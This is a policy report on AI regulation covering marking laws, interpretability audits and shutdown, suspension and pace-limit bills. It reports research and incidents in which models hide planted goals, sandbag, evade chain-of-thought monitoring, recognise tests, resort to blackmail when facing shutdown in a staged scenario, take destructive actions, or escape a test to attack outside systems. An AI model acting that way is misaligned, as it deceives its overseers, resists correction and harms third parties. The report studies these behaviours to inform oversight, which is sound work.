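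China gave companies less than six months between publishing its rules and enforcing them. California took almost two years. Becker said lawmakers wanted practical technical standards first, according to SFist's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026). Those standards now exist, so another legislature could probably require large AI companies to comply within six months. Platforms would need to agree on common metadata fields in the same period.

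By June 2026, according to Becker, California's 2024 act no longer accurately described the leading marking technologies, and the legislature had to fix it before most companies had any experience of complying. SB 1000 instead refers to specifications that a standards body has adopted and industry widely uses. Engineers can update those specifications without a new law, but only if the companies that dominate the standards body want them updated.

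## Looking inside a model: interpretability audits

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. In an interpretability audit, an examiner with access to those computations would look for problems that the model's answers might not reveal, such as a goal its developers never intended, an attempt to deceive them, or signs that it has recognised a test. Legislators might want such an audit after a loss-of-control incident, when people would ask whether the model acted on purpose and whether other models could do the same.

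Researchers have used interpretability methods to find goals planted in a model, and to find that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. They don't know how much the methods miss, so an examiner can report a problem but can't certify that a model has none.

### Why examiners can't rely on what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that its newest models could evade this monitoring when testers told them to, and concluded that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Lindsey (2026) describes a related problem in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving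 problems without writing down its reasoning, and a monitor can't flag reasoning that isn't in the text.

### The examiner's tools

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The tools below read or change these numbers.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one that detects harmful requests, researchers record the model's activations for many harmful and harmless requests. They then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Checking a new request takes one more sum, which needs little enough compute that Anthropic can run a probe on all of Fable's traffic. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a problem that nobody has thought of.

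Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without labels. The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret because the model represents many more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. People or another AI model then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reported that the company had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If the medium-sized model contained a billion, the company had found about 3 percent of them.

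Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another. A model activates a feature for Texas when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. That feature combines with the feature for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand when Amodei wrote, and he expected a model to contain millions.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. An examiner can use the same technique to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test, then check whether the model still behaves well.

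### Searching for a planted goal

Because nobody knows what is hidden in an ordinary model, researchers test audits by planting a flaw and asking someone else to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the software scoring its answers had biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes or advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to satisfy those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for this hidden goal in an experiment that compared white-box access, which lets a team examine the model's internals, with black-box access, which allows only conversation. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, count three of the four teams as successful. According to Amodei, some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

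Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, report that a single agent found the goal 13 percent of the time, and that running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The researchers had also used the puzzle while developing the agents, which may have inflated the scores. They found that interpretability and a search through the model's training data were the key tools for finding the goal. An outside examiner would probably want both, but Anthropic treats information about how it trains its models as commercially sensitive.

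Sheshadri and colleagues went beyond a single planted goal and made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

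| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Does it look inside the model? | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the opening words of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

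The best tools in the benchmark didn't look inside the model. Steering the model towards honesty hurt the auditor, because steered models often produced false confessions that led it to investigate faults they didn't have. Other white-box tools helped in particular cases. When researchers planted a bias against AI regulation by training a model on documents about it, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with a helper that wrote varied prompts.

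The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. White-box tools raised success on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models given tougher training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future frontier model, and they warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

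Interpretability may matter more when a model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags". In a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025, auditors with only black-box access could not identify which models were sandbagging.

Black-box methods did well when the models made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a light version of Anthropic's real pre-release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97 percent, but could say only that the chance was below 50 percent for each of the other two. On its own, the automated auditor flagged one of the three saboteurs. None of the saboteurs had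 been trained to conceal the sabotage, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that have been.

### Reading words the model doesn't say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a white-box tool called the Jacobian lens. For every word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that, averaged over a thousand sample texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. An examiner who applies it partway through a task gets a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say but may never say.

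The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. While the model read the emails, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 ordinary runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71 percent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for about 30 words and fragments such as "fake" and "simulation", the model called the situation a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7 percent).

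An ordinary behavioural test would have given the model a perfect score. Suppressing those patterns puts the model in an unnatural state, so the 7 percent doesn't estimate how often it would blackmail someone in real use. In the large majority of the altered runs it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. But the experiment shows that recognising the test accounted for part of the good behaviour.

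The lens also revealed traces of planted goals. For the model that Marks and colleagues had built, the top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even when the question was a multiplication problem. Those words never appeared for a comparison model without the planted goal. The researchers already knew the goal, though, and most of the other words on the list were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant". An examiner who didn't know the goal might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

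In a second model, whose training led it to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed "fraud" and "secretly" at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, and nothing unusual on other subjects. An examiner who didn't ask about code would have missed these signs. The paper doesn't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the patterns the lens can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, puts those patterns at less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

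### Negative results and the 2027 target

Sparse autoencoders were the field's most prominent tool in early 2025, but several teams have since found them disappointing. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in requests that differed from the training examples. Simple probes did better, and the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried other tasks, including spotting poor-quality data, and simpler methods gave similar results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in which they knew every true feature, and the autoencoders recovered 9 percent of those features.

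Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, by interpretability or any other method (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, May 2025). Interpretability methods make mistakes, researchers usually have no correct answer to compare the results with, and showing that a model contains no deception is much harder than finding an example of it. Nanda thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could also get around black-box tests, so he wants developers to combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability. By December 2025, his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and had turned to work it could test on current models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

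Amodei was more hopeful. In his 2025 essay, he set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also strongly expected that within five to ten years it would work like an MRI scan, dependably diagnosing problems in even very advanced models.

Amodei and Nanda disagree about how fast the field will move, but they also have different standards. Amodei's target would allow a method to miss a large minority of problems. Nanda wants a method reliable enough to trust when the model is smarter than the people checking it. A law that let a developer release a model because it had passed an interpretability audit would need a method close to Nanda's standard. Anthropic could therefore meet its 2027 target and still not have a method that justified such a law.

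By December 2026 the target looked unlikely to be met on time. In an update on 3 December, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching unspoken misbehaviour and tracing its causes. That may well be more useful, but it suggests that the team doesn't expect a general scan soon. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

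A breakthrough could still change this. In October Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, claimed that neural networks might be much easier to understand than researchers had assumed. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* discusses what would follow if he were right, but warns that he may be wrong.

### How developers use the results

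A system card is the report a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards now routinely include interpretability results. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing the model's internal signs that it has recognized a test, and another on comparing the internals of different models.

During the audit for that card, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. The tool showed cases in which Claude had recognised a test without mentioning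 it. Because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Anthropic weighs such results as evidence but doesn't let any one of them block a release. In April, suppressing signs that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a test increased its deceptive behaviour more than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model. Its June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that interpretability analysis indicates it registers these actions as transgressions as it carries them out. Anthropic released that model too, judging its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. These decisions may have been reasonable, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in releasing the models and decided for itself how much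 weight to give the internal evidence.

### Why no one can set a pass mark

The experiments above used models with planted flaws, so the researchers could tell whether an audit had succeeded. For a model that comes out of ordinary training, there is no known list of flaws to check the audit against, so a clean result is as ambiguous as a low score on a capability test. Bricken and colleagues identify this as one of the two main challenges for audits: "Did our audit catch everything?"

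How much a clean audit result lowers the chance of a hidden goal depends on how often the audit misses such goals. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden goal, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such goals 58 percent of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result cuts the chance of a hidden goal from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. If it finds them 22 percent of the time, like the average tool on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. Nobody knows the miss rate for real models, or how many of them have hidden goals. AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, since an auditor could make nine wrong guesses and still be counted as successful.

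Outside examiners also depend on the developer's tools. A sparse autoencoder or a Jacobian lens is made for one model, so an outsider must build a new one, which takes access to the weights and a lot of computing, or trust the company's. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's methods on the forum LessWrong, objects that many of the evaluators are themselves Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Simpler tools could help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a model's individual neurons, which can be used without extra training, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

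A pass mark could also make models harder to audit. A developer whose model failed could keep training it until the tool showed nothing, which might remove the problem or only hide it. In AuditBench, training models not to confess left the planted behaviours in place and made them harder to find.

Interpretability answers narrow questions better than broad ones. Developers sometimes claim to have made a model forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on hacking knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. An examiner who can inspect the model's internals could test such a claim before a regulator relied on it.

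### Duties that could bind now

In the essay that set the 2027 target, Amodei argued that it made no sense yet to require companies to perform a "brain scan" on their models, because nobody knew what such a law should require. He proposed that companies instead disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He runs a company that such a law would cover, but experiments since then support his argument against requiring scans yet. The case for disclosure is also stronger now, because developers regularly use interpretability methods and have results to report.

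A disclosure duty would require developers to report which tools they used, on which version of the model, what they found and where the tools failed. A company that used none would have to say so, because otherwise developers that never look would seem safer than those that look hardest and publish the most alarming findings. A legislature could also require blind drills like the one Treutlein and colleagues ran. An outside body would plant a flaw, and the company would report whether its auditors found it. The drills would show which companies can't find even obvious problems, though they wouldn't measure how often auditors miss natural ones.

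After an incident, investigators need to be able to reconstruct what happened inside the model. If the developer stores the text of the run and the exact version of the weights, anyone who has both can recompute the activations. Storing every activation would be impractical. A hypothetical model with 100 layers of 10,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, would produce 2 megabytes for every word fragment, or 2 terabytes for a run of a million fragments. The law could set a minimum period for keeping the text, the weights and the training data, since searching the training data helped auditors find the planted goal. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team already does this kind of forensic work on real incidents, including models' attacks on outside systems.

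Examiners also need access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers the kind of access Amodei had offered outside evaluators in September. That access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Without the architectural details, an examiner may struggle to build independent interpretability tools. A statute could require the developer to let accredited examiners run their own experiments on a model's internals, using the company's machines so that the weights stay on its premises.

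| Readiness question | Keep records, give examiners access, report methods | Pass an interpretability audit |
|---|---|---|
| Can the duty be defined? | Yes, if the statute lists the records, the access and the contents of the report | No; there is no agreed test or threshold |
| Can compliance be checked? | Mostly; an examiner can ask for a stored run and try to reproduce it | An inspector could confirm the result but not whether it means the model is safe |
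| Are there people to check it? | Few outside the companies, though record-keeping needs only ordinary auditors | Far too few for a decision that could stop a release |
| Would it have mattered in the incident? | At Hugging Face, mainly afterwards, in explaining why the agents attacked | Doubtful; closer monitoring would probably have caught the agents sooner and more cheaply |
| How soon could it bind? | Within months for records and reports; access depends on finding examiners | Not for years, and possibly never in this form |
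| Can it be revised? | Yes, if the law names the purpose and leaves the tools to a regulator | With difficulty, because developers would train models to pass it |

The shortage of examiners is the hardest of these limits to fix quickly. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Much of the work described here came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a government that wanted its own examiners after an accident would be recruiting from the companies they were supposed to examine.

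## Shutdown duties, orders to suspend a model, and limits on pace

A company can switch off a model without knowing why it misbehaved, so legislators who don't want to wait for better ways of examining models have proposed several measures that don't require knowing the cause. A shutdown duty requires a developer to keep a working way of stopping its models. A suspension order is a government instruction to stop or restrict a model. A limit on pace slows the development of more capable models, and a ban forbids models beyond some level of ability. The proposals differ most over who decides that a model has become too dangerous, and on what evidence.

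### What it takes to stop a model

Most people use a frontier model through servers that its developer owns or rents, where software passes each request to one of many running copies of the model. Engineers can stop the model by shutting down the copies or no longer sending them requests. This works without the model's cooperation, as long as the model can't reach those controls. In June 2026 Anthropic turned off two models for all users worldwide within hours of a government order.

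Agents inside a company are harder to stop, because someone first has to notice that they are doing something wrong. OpenAI took eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government server. Stopping a model also doesn't remove what it has left elsewhere. Switching off Mythos 5 would not have deleted the malicious package it published during a misconfigured test.

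### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a shutdown duty. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the breach did not inspire the bill.

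The bill would cover a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

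Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days to turn these duties into a binding rule. CISA missed its deadline for the 2022 cyber reporting rule, which it had more than three years to write. If Congress had passed the bill on 4 December 2026, the shutdown rule would have been due on 4 March 2027. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting a system down would have been due three months later, so companies might have had to comply before they saw any guidance. The four required abilities are already specific enough to bind companies directly, so Congress could save time by leaving out the rule.

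The bill also has a loophole that excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency could therefore repair it three weeks later and owe no penalty under the bill.

Its definition of an incident is much broader than California's. It covers a model that interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Taken literally, the definition would require a report if a coding agent loosened one of its own permission settings to finish a job.

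All of these count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains why the bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach. The agents escaped during a hacking test, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, which excludes the unreleased model behind most of the attack. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument too. The sponsors could fix both problems by covering models in internal use and ending the exclusion once a model escapes its test environment.

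Even with a better definition, a shutdown duty would not have helped in July without a duty to monitor the agents. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it did not know what they were doing.

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its prospects may have improved, because House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post on 18 November, and he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress met in January.

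The Senate has already blocked a simpler version. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and let the company decide whether to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's cost and revenue tests mostly resolve that objection, since few companies would meet them. Kennedy's approach has a different weakness, because the company deciding whether to use the switch would lose revenue by using it.

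### 12 June 2026: a stop without a law for it

The US government has already forced one shutdown, using export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, not to shut down AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a letter from five Democratic senators, published in August by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), the order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the United States. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which people later described as a narrow jailbreak finding.

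The order's text barred only foreign nationals, but it led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 because Anthropic could not verify nationality. On 26 June the department let a set group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The partial return suggests that a narrower suspension was workable once the two sides had agreed on who could be trusted, but they negotiated it in private for two weeks.

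The order was also a poor fit for the problem. It restricted people by nationality because export controls gave officials a way to do that, but an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Commerce probably needed the power to make Anthropic repair the filter by a certain date, or switch off one capability until the repair was done.

Within two weeks of the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department for its legal authority, technical evidence and criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*). Two of them, Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act on the same day in July. Each bill includes a power designed specifically to halt a model.

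Critics argue that one such order changes how companies interpret every later request. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 came two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this argument most fully. President Trump's June order had ruled out mandatory licensing, but the think tank argues that by August officials were deciding who got early access to new models and when the public could have them. Officials had finished a "voluntary framework" for these reviews but declined to publish it. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* (2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

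The Center for American Progress, which opposes Trump on most things, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries about how a president could use a secret process. For example, before an election, officials could treat one party's national committee as a trusted partner and refuse the other's. It has no evidence that anyone has done this. Calling the process "licensing" may make it sound better than it is, since licence applicants can usually find out what to submit and how to appeal.

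The senators who wrote in August also worried that a hospital or an allied government may plan to avoid relying on American models if it can lose access overnight for reasons it can't learn. They reported that the share price of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June suspension.

The administration has less reason than its critics to want a replacement. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools, and treats this as a sign that he would not sign new rules.

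### Who could order a stop under the bills

The three proposals below would each replace improvisation with a procedure. Their thresholds and their judges differ.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
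| What must be true first | A covered incident has already happened | The model presents an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control |
| When the company can object | Afterwards: 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, 60 days to go to court | Before the order if there is time, otherwise afterwards, at a hearing where the Secretary must justify it | Before the order, in front of the judge |
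| Could another agency act instead? | Yes | Not on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | No |

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's report on the draft's terms and a reaction from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who found the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power might still apply, because the draft concerns future risk, but officials would have to persuade a judge that a model was about to do something far worse than any model had done.

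The three proposals would have handled the June order differently. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security probably could not have acted, because researchers had found a weakness but nobody had reported an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have issued a provisional order on a preliminary determination. According to Rep. Trahan's office, that order would have expired after 45 days. A final order would have required a written finding and lasted 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have struggled to justify it, since Anthropic found that other models could do the same thing. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to justify the order to a judge before any suspension took effect.

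Anthropic's draft would also have barred Commerce from resorting to export controls to suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act would only partly prevent this, because officials could still claim to be acting for a less serious reason.

Requiring the government to go to a judge first protects companies from a vindictive official. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration has been fighting it in court since February over its designation as a supply-chain risk. But early in an emergency, the AI company has most of the evidence, and the government may not have enough to bring to a judge. The FRONTIER Act's short order followed by a hearing seems better suited to a fast-moving incident, and the order's expiry date limits the damage from a mistake.

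Its threshold is the bigger problem, because neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Medicare breach would clearly have counted as an imminent catastrophe. A second, milder kind of order would cover such breaches. If officials had evidence that a model had entered someone else's system, they might require the developer to cut its test agents off from the internet or restore a missing safeguard.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would take effect first and most other duties 18 months later. This order makes sense because a power to halt a model needs a statute, a responsible official and a court, while the tests and standards in the rest of the bill take time to write. But for those 18 months, the Secretary would have to make decisions without the tests and standards, relying on whatever CAISI and the company could supply.

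### Limits on pace

Suspension orders apply to one model at a time, but supporters of limits on pace worry about the whole series of models, especially once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a July statement, Pacing the Frontier, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

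The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which requires a way to measure growth. Suppose a rule allowed a developer's best model to no more than double its time horizon in six months, and the developer's previous model had measured 12 hours. The limit would be 24 hours. Depending on which of METR's three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was used, that model would have been well under the limit, at about three times the limit, or at more than eleven times the limit. Recursive self-improvement has no agreed measure either, as Khan noted. As a first step, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides supports, would have the government's standards institute track how much AI contributes to building AI.

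On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed a limit that needs less measurement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the company could still use the new model for safety work during the wait, and that a qualified agency could lengthen it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's claim that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, though outsiders can't tell how serious those issues were.

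A wait delays a company's research by less than the length of the wait, because its researchers keep using the older model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 72 days with the new model, so it loses 18 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same work would have taken 18 days and the company would lose 72. The rule would therefore cause little delay while each model is a modest improvement, and much more if AI self-improvement sped up sharply, which is when the rule's supporters most want it to apply.

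The wait doesn't limit how large each step can be. If every model built the next, a 90-day rule would still allow about four generations a year, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI similarly objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

Amodei would also have regulators block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to caps on computing power but proposes no values. The regulator would need to measure both capability and safety, and there is no agreed scale for either. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail for this reason, and that companies could end up continuing dangerous work with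 official approval. The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require companies to slow down now with little setup time. That is plausible for a fixed wait, which needs only a number of days and a list of companies, but much less plausible for a growth cap.

Bullock welcomed Amodei's essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted contained none of these limits. A legislature could easily test the company's sincerity by putting the 60-day wait into a bill and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

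### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the pause is far easier to define.

The ban would cover AI that outperforms people across most mental tasks, or that could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). It would also prohibit what Casar calls "AI building AI". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that a system would count if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular model meets this definition, using tests that can miss abilities. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and a court could force a company to dissolve, and penalties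 that severe usually call for a clearer definition of the crime.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause could take effect the day the law passed, and large training runs are hard to hide from a government that can question a company's staff. But the ban on modifying models would also stop developers from retraining one to fix a dangerous flaw, so the bill would need an exception for repairs. A president who disliked the new department could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

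Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants them to make a pause their top priority. To enact one, they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

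### Copies, customers and competitors

Developers cannot shut down a model once its weights are published, so an order to suspend a model is most useful in the four to seven months before open models catch up. The Kill Switch Act's test is whether a company offers a model through a hosted service, which also seems to exclude companies that only publish the weights.

Sudden shutdowns can also hurt people who depend on the model. A hospital that uses it to sort patients' messages, or a security team responding to an attack, could lose it without warning. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider this risk, and its list of milder measures includes slowing a model, disabling one capability, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. These options have to be prepared in advance. Developers would need to keep an older model ready to take over, and critical customers would need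 to have tried it. A criminal who gained control of an off switch could cut off every customer at once, so developers should require several people to approve its use.

The objection about foreign rivals is strongest against a pause. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Sanders and Casar bill would address this through international agreements and export controls, which the United States can seek but can't guarantee. A pause longer than four to seven months could let the best open models, several of them Chinese, catch up, though their progress might also slow with fewer American models to imitate. A 90-day wait would concede much less to rivals. In the example with a modest improvement, a company that introduced three new models a year would lose 54 days.

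### How ready these measures are

| Readiness question | Keep a way to stop a model | Power to order a suspension | Wait before a model helps build its successor | Cap on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the duty be defined? | Yes; the Kill Switch Act's four abilities are clear | The procedure can; the danger that justifies an order remains a judgement | Mostly; "much more capable" needs a definition | No; there is no agreed measure |
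| Can compliance be checked? | Yes, with drills | Yes for public services; internal use needs inspectors | Partly, from logs of which model staff used | No |
| Are there people to check it? | Yes; ordinary IT auditors could run most drills | Few officials could judge the evidence within hours | A few inspectors at each company | Very few |
| Would it have mattered in the incident? | Little at Hugging Face, where nobody knew there was anything to stop | Little at Hugging Face; more if a model were still doing harm after discovery | No at Hugging Face | Unclear |
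| How soon could it bind? | Within months, if the statute lists the abilities | As soon as the law passes | Within months, if the statute sets the number of days | Not for years |
| Can it be revised? | Yes | Yes; each order can expire | Yes, if an agency can change the number | With difficulty, if the measure is in the statute |

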